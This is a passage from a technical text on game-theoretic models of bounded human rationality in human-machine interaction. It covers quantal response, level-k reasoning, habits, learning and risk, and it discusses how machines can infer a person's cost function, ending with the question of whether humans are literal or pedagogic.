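Most of the solutions so far assume that the person finds the exact best response. The off-switch game relaxed this assumption with a single error rate, which was enough to work out when a machine should stop deferring, but not to predict which mistakes people are likely to make. To predict those mistakes, a designer needs a model of **bounded rationality**, meaning choice that falls short of the best response because of noise or limited attention, memory or computation.

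### What a formal player needs

Before anyone can solve a game, the designer has to specify what actions the human player can take, what they see and remember, how deeply they reason about the other player, how noisy their choices are, and what they try to minimise.

The set of actions has to be finite or compact, because otherwise a best or worst action may not exist. For a single number such as the cursor's position, compact means a range of limited length that includes both ends. In the cursor game, the edges of the screen keep h between −1 and 1. Without them, a cautious machine would have no worst case to plan for, because its cost grows without limit as the cursor moves away. If the numbers of players and actions are finite and the players may randomise, the game also has at least one equilibrium, as John Nash proved.

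Real people do things that aren't on the list. Albaba and Yildiz (2019), in *Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems via an Interplay Between Reinforcement Learning and Game Theory*, point out that pilots sometimes ignore air traffic controllers and their collision-avoidance system. Engineers had designed that system around a deterministic pilot model, but only 13% of pilots' reactions matched the model.

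What people remember is also hard to determine. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) analysed 90 people playing rock-paper-scissors. For 36 of them, the next move depended significantly on whether they had just won, lost or tied, where chance alone would produce about four or five such people. An ideal player would ignore the last result, and a player without memory couldn't use it. What players know about the future also affects their choices. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments the paper uses for comparison, people cooperated about 38% of the time when each round had a 75% chance of leading to another, but only 21% when they knew there would be exactly four rounds, even though both games last four rounds on average.

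Nobody can observe depth of reasoning or noise directly, and different limits can produce the same mistake. A cursor at −0.15 instead of −0.2 could be due to shallow reasoning, an old habit or an unsteady hand. The cost function is also hard to specify. People change their aims halfway through a task or misunderstand the game from the start, and estimating a cost from behaviour requires separate methods.

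### Noisy best responses

The most common way to add noise is the **quantal response**, in which cheaper actions are more likely but not certain. The usual version is the logit formula:

P(a) = exp(−λ c(a)) / Σ exp(−λ c(b))

Here c(a) is the cost of action a, the sum runs over all actions b, and λ is the person's *precision*. At λ = 0, every action is equally likely. As λ grows, the choice approaches the exact best response. With λ = 100 and two actions, the person picks the lower-cost one 73% of the time if the costs differ by 0.01, and more than 99% of the time if they differ by 0.05. The person therefore makes high-cost mistakes less often than low-cost ones, which a single error rate can't capture.

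In the cursor game, the part of the person's cost that depends on h is half the squared distance from the best response. Putting that into the formula gives a normal distribution centred on the best response, with variance 1/λ. For λ = 100, the standard deviation is 0.1, or a twentieth of the width of the screen.

This noise raises the machine's average cost more than the person's, because the machine's cost rises twice as steeply as the cursor strays. With m fixed at −0.2, the machine's average cost rises from 0.020 to 0.030, and the person's from 0.144 to 0.149. A designer who knew only the person's average position would underestimate the machine's cost by a third.

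The amount of noise also depends on the machine. When the machine copies the cursor, the person's cost function has a flatter minimum, so an error of a given size raises it less. The model therefore predicts a slightly wider spread, with a standard deviation of 0.112 around +0.2. The published tests don't check this prediction, because Chasnov and colleagues compared each person's median position with the predicted equilibria, and a median removes most of the variation within a trial.

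When both players are noisy and each responds to the other's actual behaviour, the result is a *quantal response equilibrium*, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. In the cursor game it is centred on the Nash equilibrium because the costs are quadratic, but in other games the centre moves. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) uses a game in which one player picks Up or Down and the other picks Left or Right. The first player earns X for Up and Left, 1 for Down and Right, and −1 otherwise. The second earns 1 when the first earns −1, and −1 otherwise.

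If X rises from 1 to 9, the first player still chooses Up exactly half the time at the Nash equilibrium, since any other frequency would give the second player a reason to favour one side. In a logit equilibrium with λ = 1, the first player instead chooses Up about 76% of the time, and the second chooses Left about 26% of the time. Goeree and colleagues cite several laboratory experiments in which people chose Up more often as its payoff rose.

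### Reasoning a few steps deep

A second approach keeps the best responses exact but limits how deeply the players reason about each other. In a *level-k* model, a level-0 player follows a simple rule, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on.

If the person in the cursor game assumes that the machine will choose m = 0, their best response is h = −0.133. A person who thinks one step further expects the machine to copy that position, and so moves to −0.178. The next step gives −0.193. Each step closes two-thirds of the remaining distance to the Nash equilibrium at −0.2.

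The *cognitive hierarchy* model is similar, but each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. Modellers often make the share of level-k players proportional to τᵏ/k!, where τ is the average level. With τ = 1, levels 0 and 1 are equally common. A person who expects the machine to be equally likely to choose 0 or −0.133 responds to the average and moves to −0.156.

These positions are so close that the cursor game would be a poor test of reasoning depth. If the standard deviation is 0.1, an experimenter would need about 160 independent observations for an 80% chance of distinguishing −0.178 from −0.2. A bigger problem is that every step of reasoning treats the machine's number as fixed. Against a copying machine, people settled near +0.2, which this model can't explain at any depth.

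Level-k models are more useful when people have to act before they can learn by trial and error. Zheng and colleagues note that limited steps of reasoning explain people's choices in guessing games. In one well-known example, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, level-1 players choose 33 and level-2 players choose 22, while the Nash equilibrium is 0.

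Level-k models also make large problems manageable. Albaba and Yildiz review simulations of 180 pilots sharing the sky with unmanned aircraft, and of 50 drivers sharing a road with an automated car. Finding an equilibrium among that many players would be extremely slow. In a level-k model, the behaviour of the lower level is already known, so a computer can train each new level as a single decision-maker using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error. The drawback is that the designer has to invent the level-0 player, and every level above depends on that choice.

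Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, study players who differ in precision and underestimate how precisely others respond, and show that the cognitive hierarchy model is a special case of their model. A designer can therefore combine noise and limited depth of reasoning in one model, though the two may then be hard to estimate separately.

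### Habits and limited information

The logit formula can look arbitrary, but it also follows from a limit on information. Suppose the person starts with a habit π₀, a probability for each action before they think about the current situation. Changing the habit takes mental effort, so the person picks new probabilities π that minimise

Σ π(a) c(a) + (1/λ) Σ π(a) log[π(a)/π₀(a)]

The first sum is the average cost. The second measures how far the person has moved away from the habit, and 1/λ is the price of moving. The solution is

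π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(−λ c(a))

If the habit makes every action equally likely, this is the logit formula again. Otherwise, the habit pulls the choice towards itself.

For example, let λ = 100 and suppose the person habitually keeps the cursor near the centre, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the machine holds m = −0.2, the best response is −0.2, but the person's average position is only −0.16. Responding this way takes about one bit of information, as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the machine then copies the average position, the two settle at about −0.145, so the habit changes where the game ends, which plain noise does not do.

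Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun (2021), in *Bounded rational response equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions*, tested these ideas with three versions of Braun and colleagues' physical prisoner's dilemma. All three had the same Nash equilibrium, in which both players defect. The second player faced the same forces in every version, but the first player had more to lose by straying from the equilibrium in one version and less in another.

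If people played the Nash equilibrium, they would behave the same in all three versions. With quantal responses, the first player should defect more often when the penalty for straying is large and less often when it is small, while the second player's behaviour should stay the same. The first player's defection rate shifted as predicted, and the change was highly significant, while the second player's behaviour did not change significantly. A single precision for each player (2.14 for the first and 3.04 for the second) described the defection rates well in all three versions.

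However, the first player chose positions right next to the equilibrium, at the very end of the bar, less often than the formula predicted. Lindig-León and colleagues attributed this to habit. In the first trial of each block, before they could have learned the forces, first players mostly started near the middle. Including this habit in the model made the fit significantly better. The explanation is more convincing because they measured the habit separately instead of adjusting it until the model matched.

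The statistics come from only eight pairs of players, all of them human. Simulated players that learned by trial and error produced the same shifts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that mistakes depend on how much a player loses by making them, but it doesn't show that limited information processing causes the mistakes.

### Forgetting, and switching goals

A person who shares a robot arm may give up their own goal after seeing the robot head for another. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, modelled this by assuming that the person remembers only the last k steps. From those steps, the person guesses the robot's goal. If it differs from their own, then at each step

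P(switch to the robot's goal) = w

P(keep own goal) = 1 − w

The variable w represents the person's *adaptability*. The robot can't directly observe w or the person's goal, so it keeps a probability for each combination of the two and updates these probabilities as the person moves the joystick. Someone who keeps pushing left while the robot moves right probably has a low w.

In the experiment, the robot earned a reward of 11 for reaching the better of two bottles and 10 for the other, and lost 0.32 for each step spent in open disagreement. If the robot insists, a person with adaptability w takes an average of 1/w steps to switch. If we ignore the length of the route, insisting gains 1 and loses an average of 0.32/w, so it is worthwhile when w is above 0.32. The robot should therefore insist when w is 0.5, where it would lose 0.64 on average, and give in when w is 0.25, where insisting would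 lose 1.28.

Fifty-one people used a joystick to clear two bottles from a table, three times each. They said beforehand which bottle they wanted to take first, and the experimenters then made the other one the better choice. One group had a robot that always went to the better bottle, another had a robot that followed the person's preference, and a third had the robot that estimated w. The model used k = 1, because most people who changed their minds were reacting to the robot's previous action.

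With the estimating robot, 9 of 16 people finished the last trial at the better bottle. With the robot that followed preferences, 15 of 17 took their original choice every time. People trusted the estimating robot significantly more than the one that ignored them. They didn't trust it significantly less than the one that followed their preferences, although a modest difference could easily go undetected in groups this small. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports similar results for carrying objects together and for moving around each other.

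The experimenters decided which bottle was better, and participants had little reason to care and had heard in advance that the robot had "a mind of its own". Someone with a real reason for choosing the left bottle might show a much lower w, and a robot that treated their firmness as stubbornness would learn nothing from it about the bottle.

### Learning what the machine can do

Sometimes a person chooses badly because they don't yet understand the machine. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath et al., 2017) studies a game with a common payoff in which the robot knows the payoffs and the person doesn't, the reverse of an assistance game. In each round, the robot acts and the person best-responds according to the payoffs they believe are true. The person then learns the true payoffs for the robot's latest action with some probability,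 set at 0.9 in the study.

The task was again to clear a table. The payoff is the number of objects that end up in the bins:

| Robot's action | Person clears the cups | Person also moves a bin | Person also moves a bin and empties a bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The robot can knock a bin off the table, and it can't lift the farther bottle while the bottle is full of water. People don't know this, so at first they just clear the cups.

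Over three rounds, the best plan is to try for both bottles every time. The robot expects to fail in the first round, but the failure is worthwhile because it shows the person what the robot needs. The expected payoffs for the three rounds are 0, 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and 0.99 × 4 = 3.96, for a total of 7.56. Picking up the nearer bottle every time gives 6.78, and staying idle gives 6.

If the robot expects any failure to teach the person everything, it instead starts with the nearer bottle, where failure is less severe, and then tries for both, expecting a total of 8.56. But dropping a bin doesn't show the person how heavy a full bottle is. If people learn only from what they see, the robot earns nothing in the second round and the total is 4.6.

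Sixty people did the task with one robot or the other. Teams earned 42% more with the robot that expected gradual learning. They earned 52% more in a version where the experimenter asked people after each round what they would do next and told the robot whether they had learned. Asking also makes planning much easier, because the work then grows only in proportion to the number of actions and rounds. Otherwise the robot has to track, for each action, whether the person has never seen it, may have learned its payoffs or has definitely learned them, which for ten actions means 59,049 combinations.

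Even a successful model did not fully capture how people behaved. In the version without questions, only 73% had learned to empty the bottle by the second round, although everyone had by the third. Three of the eleven people working with the better robot emptied the bottle in the first round, before they could have known that it mattered, and explained that there was enough time. The model did not account for that reason. The experimenter also told people when the robot's motors had exceeded their limits and explained what that meant, so the learning rate might be much lower for someone alone at home with a robot that has just stopped.

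### Risk

A person may understand the game perfectly and still refuse the action with the lowest average cost, because it could go badly wrong. Capponi, Ghanadan and Stern (2017), in *Risk-Sensitive Cooperative Games for Human-Machine Systems*, give the human a cost that can include this. Their main example, with a single kind of cost C and a weight of 1 on its average, is

ρ = E[C] + θ Var[C]

where E is the average, Var is the variance and θ measures the dislike of risk. Suppose an automated taxi can take a route that always lasts 20 minutes, or one that lasts 10 minutes with probability 0.8 and 40 minutes with probability 0.2. The second averages 16 minutes with a variance of 144. A passenger with θ = 0 prefers it, but anyone with θ above about 0.028 prefers the reliable route.

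Uncertainty about θ is a second source of risk for the taxi. If 80% of passengers have θ = 0 and 20% have θ = 0.1, the variable route has an average cost of 18.9 across all passengers, compared with 20 for the reliable route. A taxi designed to minimize the average cost should therefore take the variable route. One designed to keep the cost low for at least 90% of passengers should take the reliable route, because the variable route has a cost of 30.4 for the more cautious 20%. Capponi and colleagues define an equilibrium that accounts for both kinds of risk and show that it reduces to the original assistance game when both players are risk-neutral.

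The formula can rank a route below one that is never faster. Under it, someone with θ = 0.2 would choose a certain 20 minutes over an even chance of 5 or 20 minutes, which nobody would do, because the variance adds 11.25 to the average of 12.5. The average of the slowest tenth of journeys measures risk without this flaw. The evidence comes from computer studies, so it shows what risk-sensitive people would do, not how sensitive real passengers are to risk.

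### A model that fits anything

Each of these models has parameters that a designer can adjust to fit the data, so a good fit may be weak evidence for the model. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) treats a quantal response as an exact best response to payoffs with random errors added. It proves that if the designer can choose the error distribution freely, quantal response equilibrium can match any behaviour in any finite game, as long as people choose every action at least occasionally. This holds even if the errors average zero and are independent of one another.

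An example from Goeree and colleagues shows how a model with hand-picked errors can explain why people almost always choose the worse of two options. One option pays 1 and the other pays 2. The player perceives the second payoff without error, but the error on the first is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. These errors average zero, yet the first option looks better 90% of the time.

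More data from the same game doesn't help, because the designer can match any observed frequencies. The logit formula is much stricter because only λ is free. In the cursor game, changing λ can widen or narrow the distribution but can't move its centre. Adding a habit can move the centre, so it can hide a wrong assumption about how people play. Suppose a designer wrongly believes that people treat a copying machine's number as fixed. At m = 0.2, people's best response would then be −0.067, but the observed position is +0.2. If the designer adds a habit centred at 0.47, with the same pull as the cost, the model predicts the observed position.

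The same designer gets caught by changing the machine. If m is fixed at −0.2, the model with that habit predicts a cursor at +0.13, while real people settled near −0.2. The correct model, in which people respond to a cost that moves with the machine, gets both cases right without any habit. (The random swap of left and right makes such a habit implausible anyway, but a fit to one machine wouldn't reveal that.)

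Haile and colleagues likewise recommend keeping the distribution of errors fixed, changing the payoffs and testing the predicted change in behaviour. With fixed errors, for instance, the action whose payoff rises most relative to the others can't become less popular. Goeree and colleagues instead restrict the responses. In their "regular" version, a better action must always be more likely than a worse one, and raising an action's payoff while the others stay the same must make it more likely. In the Up-and-Down game with X = 9, these rules allow only a sixth of all possible combinations of choice frequencies, so most possible data would contradict the model. In *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and colleagues go further and predict a set of possible outcomes, so they don't have to choose a particular formula for the noise.

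These replies make the theory testable, but it doesn't always pass the tests. Haile and colleagues list one study in which a single error distribution explained how behaviour changed between versions of a game, another that formally rejected a fixed distribution, and a third in which a fixed distribution predicted badly across different games. Errors seem to grow with the size of the payoffs and to change with practice. Goeree and colleagues give the example of a 25-cent mistake, which is unlikely when people are choosing between pennies but common when they are choosing between hundreds of dollars. A designer who estimates λ from volunteers playing for points should therefore expect a different λ on the road.

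By this standard, Lindig-León and colleagues' experiment provides stronger evidence than a good fit alone. They changed the payoffs, predicted which player would shift and in which direction, and didn't need a new precision value for each version of the game.

### Correlated mistakes

In an ordinary quantal response equilibrium, the players' mistakes are independent. But two players who see the same signal or share a history may tend to make matching choices. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, October 2026) presents a model that allows for such correlation.

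It builds on the *correlated equilibrium*, in which an imaginary mediator draws a pair of actions and privately recommends one to each player, as traffic lights do. This arrangement is an equilibrium if neither player gains on average by disobeying any recommendation. Zhao and colleagues relax the condition by allowing a gain of up to γ, called the slack. Many patterns of play usually satisfy the relaxed condition, so Zhao and colleagues pick the most random one.

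Take Anwar and Georgalos's prisoner's dilemma, which pays 30 points each for cooperating, 17 each for defecting, and 37 and 0 when only one defects. A player told to cooperate would gain 7 by defecting against a cooperator and 17 against a defector, so the condition is

7 P(both cooperate) + 17 P(only this player cooperates) ≤ γ

With γ = 0, both players always defect. With γ = 1, they both cooperate in about 6% of rounds, and each cooperates alone in about 3.4%. If each player cooperated just as often but chose independently, they would both cooperate in fewer than 1% of rounds.

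The model fitted existing data from people playing twelve two-action games better than the logit equilibrium did, with an average mismatch of 0.0040 compared with 0.0093, where zero is a perfect fit. But the main version has a separate slack for each player and action, so in these games it uses four adjustable numbers to describe four frequencies that must add up to one. The logit model has one adjustable number. A fairer comparison uses a single slack, which gave a mismatch of 0.0072, still better than the logit model's. All of these figures measure fit to the same data used to set the slacks, so they leave Haile and colleagues' objection unanswered.

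The result most relevant to human-in-the-loop design is also the weakest, because no person played against an AI. Zhao and colleagues instead multiplied how often people chose each action in the human games by how often six OpenAI models chose each action in separate one-off decisions. Multiplying the frequencies removes any correlation, so the ordinary logit model, which assumes independence, unsurprisingly fitted these artificial pairs better, with a mismatch of 0.089 compared with 0.100. The result can't show whether people and machines make correlated mistakes when they interact, as a driver and a controller reacting to the same bend in the road easily could.

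A designer also cannot assume that an AI model makes the same mistakes as people. Zheng and colleagues had six language models from 2024 and early 2025, since superseded, play rock-paper-scissors against a simple program with a fixed pattern. People won about six more rounds than they lost, while the models lost about six more than they won. The models used some of the same rules of thumb as people, but applied them more rigidly.

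### Which limit to model

A designer rarely has enough data to estimate every limit at once, so it makes sense to start with the one that matters most for the task.

| Task | Limit to start with | What to measure separately |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous adjustment with feedback, as in the cursor game | Noise (quantal response) | Spread of actions while the machine holds still |
| A practised movement | Habit and limited information | Where people move before they have learned the forces |
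| A brief encounter among many strangers, as in traffic | Depth of reasoning (level-k) | What people do when they ignore everyone else |
| Choosing between a few goals with a robot that may disagree | Memory and willingness to switch | How often people switch when the robot insists |
| First use of an unfamiliar machine | Gradual learning | What people expect the machine to do after each failure |
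| Uncertain delays or losses | Attitude to risk | Choices between a reliable option and a variable one |

Some tasks need two of these models. A new driver in a car that sometimes takes over the steering may steer imprecisely and also misunderstand what the car can do. Experience should correct the misunderstanding but may not make the steering more precise. A designer who fits only a noise level to the early drives would treat errors caused by misunderstanding as imprecise steering, and might give the car more authority when the driver only needed an explanation.

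## Finding out what the human wants

A designer predicts a player's behaviour from the player's cost function. With real people, the designer usually has to work out the cost function from the behaviour instead, a task known as the **inverse problem**.

Inferring what a person wants from how they play a game is difficult because their behaviour also depends on how they expect the machine to react. Suppose a designer watches someone play the cursor game against a copying machine and sees both h and m settle at 0.2. The designer knows that the person's best response has the form h = m/3 − b and wants to find b. If the designer assumes that the person treats m as fixed, then 0.2 = 0.2/3 − b, which gives b = −2/15. The true value is +2/15. Although the measurement was exact, the designer gets the sign of the preference wrong because the person did not treat m as fixed.

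### What a machine can't learn by holding still

Trials with several fixed values of m avoid that mistake and give the correct line, h = m/3 − 2/15.

But two terms in the person's cost, 7m²/30 − 22m/75, contain only m. As in the common-payoff version of the game, these terms don't affect the cursor while m is fixed. Noisy choices don't reveal them either, because an amount that is the same for every action cancels out of the logit formula.

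Those terms determine what the person wants the machine to do. Imagine a second person whose cost leaves them out:

c_H = h²/2 − hm/3 + 2h/15

| Machine's rule | First person's cursor | Second person's cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Holds m = −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Holds m = 0 | −0.133 | −0.133 |
| Holds m = 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Copies the cursor (m = h) | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Copies the cursor and adds 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

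No number of trials with a fixed m would distinguish these two people. But the first wants the machine to choose 0.7, while the second wants it to choose −1 if m must lie between −1 and 1. Similarly, a driver may hate the way a controller brakes, but if nothing the driver does affects the braking, a recording of the driver's steering may show no sign of that dislike.

The machine therefore has to vary its policy, and not only its action, to learn what the person wants from it.

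### Working backwards to a cost

**Inverse optimal control** is the standard family of methods for this. The designer chooses a form for the cost with some unknown weights, records behaviour, and looks for the weights under which that behaviour would have been the best choice. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the same idea under the name that computer scientists use.)

In the cursor game the calculation fits on a few lines. Suppose the designer has found the best-response line from trials with fixed m, and writes the missing terms as ½gm² + km. When the machine copies the cursor, with or without a constant added, m moves by one unit for each unit that h moves. The person stops where the two slopes of the cost add up to zero:

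(h − m/3 + 2/15) + (gm + k − h/3) = 0

Against the plain copying machine, the first person stops at h = m = 0.2, which gives 0.2g + k = −0.2. Against the machine that adds 0.6, they stop at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, which gives 0.7g + k = 1/30. Solving the two equations gives g = 7/15 and k = −22/75, the true values.

The designer still doesn't know the scale of the cost. Doubling every term leaves the best responses unchanged, and with noisy choices, doubling the cost and halving the precision λ gives the same behaviour. Designers therefore usually fix one weight by convention, often the one on effort. For the same reason, solving the inverse problem doesn't give the designer the conversion rate between the person's cost and the machine's, which is needed to interpret the authority weight α.

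For a game that runs over time, the designer can turn the Riccati equation around. Take the person and the robot holding up a tall load, where a = 1, b = r = 1 and each player corrects a tilt in proportion to it. If p₁ is the strength of the person's correction and p₂ the robot's, the person's weight on tilt is

q₁ = p₁² − 2(1 − p₂)p₁

A person with a light touch (p₁ = 0.2) beside a strong robot (p₂ = 1.8) has q₁ = 0.36, and so does a person who does most of the work (p₁ = 1.8) beside a weak robot (p₂ = 0.2). Two people who care equally about the load can therefore behave very differently, so a light touch doesn't prove indifference. If the designer ignores the robot by setting p₂ = 0, the formula gives q₁ = −0.36 for both people, which would mean they wanted the load to tip over.

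### Estimating the person's rule during a movement

A robot that shares a task with someone can't wait for a complete set of trials. In *Differential game theory for versatile physical human–robot interaction*, Li, Carboni and colleagues (2019) had the robot estimate the person's control law while the two were moving. The control law is the rule that turns the current error into a force. Li explains in ASME's *Game Theory Helps Robot Design* that the robot can predict how far its own motors would move the handle, so it attributes any difference from that prediction to the person.

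Musić and Hirche, in *Haptic Shared Control for Human-Robot Collaboration*, write out a version of the method and extend it from reaching to following a moving target. Simplified to one dimension, with the person's force modelled as −Lx, it repeats these steps:

1. Predict the next deviation x̂ from the current estimate of L and the robot's own force.
2. Measure the actual deviation x.
3. Change the estimate of L at a rate proportional to (x̂ − x)x.
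4. Solve the game again with the new estimate and update the robot's rule.

If the handle is to the right of the target and ends up further left than predicted, the person must be correcting more strongly than the robot assumed, so the robot raises its estimate.

Step 3 also contains the method's main weakness. When x is zero, the estimate stops changing, so the robot learns nothing about a person who makes no errors. Hafs and colleagues describe this as a paradox of earlier game-based controllers, including Li's, in which the person's cost function may be impossible to identify when the pair does the task well. As in the cursor game, the remedy is to make something vary. Musić and Hirche's simulation used a target path built from sine waves, with twice as many frequencies as unknown parameters, and the estimates reached the true values.

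Musić and Hirche also tried the method with a person who tracked a moving target through a haptic device, which applies forces to the hand. The robot's rule settled to constant values and tracking improved. Nobody knew the person's true rule, though, so the steady values don't prove that the estimate was right. Sensor noise also forced them to slow the learning down, and with the robot assisting they set the learning rate to a thousandth of the value in the simulation.

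In Li and colleagues' experiments, the person held a handle at the end of a robot arm and moved it to a set position. The commentary *Ask this robot for a helping hand* (Drnach and Ting, 2019) describes the results. In simulations, the robot adapted to a person whose strength slowly returned and to one whose behaviour varied a lot, as it may after an injury. With healthy volunteers, the robot gave more help when they were too weak to finish the reach, and gradually shifted from helping to opposing them as they improved.

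The robot estimates a rule, but different causes can produce the same rule. A patient who pushes weakly may be unable to push harder or may not be trying to. To infer a cost from the rule, the designer has to assume that the person is playing a best response and choose a form for the cost. Musić and Hirche object that earlier studies of reaching don't support the cost that Li and colleagues assumed. One of those studies found that people minimise jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Musić and Hirche also cite an experiment by Inga and colleagues in which people's cost functions changed when they switched from manual to shared control, which suggests that a cost measured without the robot may be wrong once the robot is involved.

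*Guiding Co-Adaptation in Physically interacting Human-Robot Teams* (Flipse, 2021), a master's thesis, extended the approach to a steering wheel and compared two uses for the estimate. One robot compensated by doing more when the person did less, and the other mirrored the person's effort. In a study with 18 participants, both robots improved performance over manual control. The compensating robot improved it more, but people contributed a smaller share of the control, according to both the robot's estimate and their own perception. That agreement is some evidence that the robot was estimating something real. Because the robot acts on the estimate, the estimate also changes the behaviour of the person it describes.

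### Fitting the cost directly

Hafs and colleagues' wrist exoskeleton estimates the person's cost function. It starts with estimated weights and solves the game to calculate how both players would have moved during a recent stretch of movement. It then compares the result with the measured torques and deviations, adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch, and repeats until the fit is good. With the fitted weights, it solves the game for the next stretch and applies the robot's part of the solution. The weight on the person's effort is fixed at 1, which sets the scale for the other weights. The method assumes that people correct errors in position and velocity separately.

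In a test of the estimates, ten people tracked a target actively for one minute and stayed passive for another. The estimated weight on position error rose to a plateau within about 15 seconds when people were active and fell close to zero when they were passive. The weight on velocity error was too small to show a significant difference between the two conditions. In the second experiment, about 74% of the variation in the position weight was between people and 26% was within the same person, so the weight does reflect a characteristic of the individual.

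It is less clear whether the estimated position weight describes what the person wants. In a third experiment, Hafs and colleagues tested four values, from 0 to 1, of λ, the parameter that shifts the robot's emphasis towards saving the human's effort. The estimated weight fell as λ rose. The calculation already accounts for the robot's cost, so a fixed preference should have given roughly the same weight each time. People may have cared less about errors when the robot helped more, or the weight may partly reflect behaviour that the model leaves out. Hafs and colleagues use the weight as a measure of involvement in the task, which seems safer than treating it as a measure of preference.

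The size of the remaining error supports the same conclusion. The model's torque predictions were off by about 0.3 newton metres on average, mostly because they were too low. Hafs and colleagues think this is because the model leaves out sensory and muscle noise, and so misses the errors that this noise causes and people have to correct.

### Finding the optimum without the cost

A machine whose only aim is to give the person what they want needs only the lowest point of the cost, which is what the algorithm by Isa and colleagues looks for. The machine keeps an estimate (ĥ, m̂) of that point. With the settings used in the experiments, each round has three steps:

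1. Hold m = m̂ and record where the person settles, h′.
2. Use the sloped rule m = (h − ĥ) + m̂ and record where both numbers settle, (h″, m″).
3. Replace ĥ with h′ and m̂ with m″.

Step 1 finds the person's best response to the current guess, and step 2 gives them a way to move m. In the cursor game, a machine that starts from (0, 0) first measures the cursor at −0.133. While it copies the person, both numbers settle at 0.2, so its new estimate is (−0.133, 0.2). The next round gives (−0.067, 0.478), which is much closer to the true optimum at (0.1, 0.7). For the second person in the earlier table, the first round would move m̂ to −0.4 instead, so the machine starts to distinguish the two people after one round.

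The method also tolerates a wrong assumption about how much of the machine's reaction the person notices, because at the true optimum the person has no reason to move whether they notice all of it or only some. If they notice none of it, however, they behave in step 2 as they did in step 1, and the machine can get stuck at a wrong estimate.

The 80 people in the one-dimensional test were split evenly among eight starting points, all 0.65 away from the optimum. Each person played ten rounds of two ten-second trials, and the machine used the average position over the last five seconds of each trial. The estimates approached the optimum from all eight points and closely followed the simulations, in which the error in m̂ halves every round after the first. The three higher-dimensional tests, with 20 people each, also succeeded but needed more trials per round because the machine has to test each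 slope separately. Trials lasted 25 seconds when the person controlled two numbers.

Prescribing the cost let Isa and colleagues compare the result with a known answer, but it also made the task easier. The screen showed the cost as the size of a circle, which people can judge at a glance, and the experimenters removed anyone who failed an attention check five times. A person in an exoskeleton has to sense their own effort, which may take minutes and be much noisier.

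A machine that has learned only the person's optimum, and not their cost function, can't predict how they would respond to a different controller or calculate what they would lose by compromising. This approach suits a prosthesis better than a car whose controller must avoid collisions.

### Goals or mistakes?

Isa and colleagues' algorithm and inverse optimal control both assume that people choose roughly what is best for them. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't justify that assumption. They explain behaviour as the product of a reward, what the person wants, and a *planner*, whatever process turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions, and many combinations of reward and planner produce the same ones.

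Here are three for the first person in the cursor game:

- They want the cost to be low and always choose the best position.
- They want the cost to be high and always choose the worst position for that purpose.
- They don't care about the cost, and move the cursor by a fixed habit for each machine that happens to give the same positions.

All three explanations fit the person's behaviour against every possible machine, including those with sloped rules. Varying the machine's policy distinguished two people who were both assumed to be rational, but it can't distinguish these explanations.

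Armstrong and Mindermann prove that picking the simplest explanation, as a scientist normally would, doesn't work either, because absurd explanations like the last two are about as simple as any explanation can be. The second of the three differs from the first by little more than two minus signs. The true account of a real person, with all their biases, is probably more complicated than any of the three.

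A machine designed to help the person should choose m = 0.7 under the first explanation and stay as far from 0.7 as possible under the second. If it only had to predict the person, it wouldn't matter which explanation was right.

The obvious solution is to add an assumption, and some assumptions are supported by evidence. In the cursor game, Chasnov and colleagues told people what to minimise, and their positions matched the predicted best responses. Because the experimenters set the goal, the experiment tested how people plan. A designer can then assume that people plan the same way when they have their own goals in a similar task. One could still suspect that the participants secretly wanted a tall rectangle, but that doubt is much less reasonable than the one about people in general. The argument gets weaker as the task becomes less like the laboratory one, and it gives little help with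 choices such as saving for retirement, where people's mistakes are well documented and nobody can prescribe the goal.

Other kinds of data help in a similar way. The designer can ask people what they want, but an answer is itself an action, and someone who wanted the opposite and always misreported it would give the same answer. The designer therefore also has to assume that people answer truthfully, which is easy to accept. Physical measurements avoid this difficulty. Isa and colleagues point out that people are known to minimise the energy they use in walking, and that researchers can measure that energy from their breathing. However, a patient learning to walk again may care more about not falling, which breathing measurements don't capture.

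I would not read the theorem as a reason to give up on inferring goals.

A designer has to base the assumption about the human's rationality on something other than the behaviour being explained, and should be able to say what that is.

### Assuming that the person is teaching

When the person knows that the machine is learning, an especially important assumption about the planner is whether the person chooses actions partly to inform the machine. In an assistance game the person may do this, and a machine that expects it can learn faster. Milli and Dragan (2019) asked in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* what happens when the machine expects teaching but the person is just doing the task.

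In one example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If the grass is allowed, a "literal" person, who only wants to arrive, is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a "pedagogic" person, who wants to inform the robot, always takes the grass. If it isn't allowed, both take the pavement.

Suppose both possibilities are equally likely at first, and the person takes the pavement. A robot that expects a literal person now gives a probability of 1/3 to the grass being allowed. A robot that expects teaching gives it zero. To see what the difference costs, let the robot earn 3 for crossing permitted grass, lose 1 for crossing forbidden grass, and get 0 for staying off. The average payoffs are:

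| | Pedagogic person | Literal person |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot expects teaching** | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| **Robot expects literal behaviour** | 1 | 1 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the same ranking holds in every common-payoff game, apart from possible ties. From best to worst, the pairs are:

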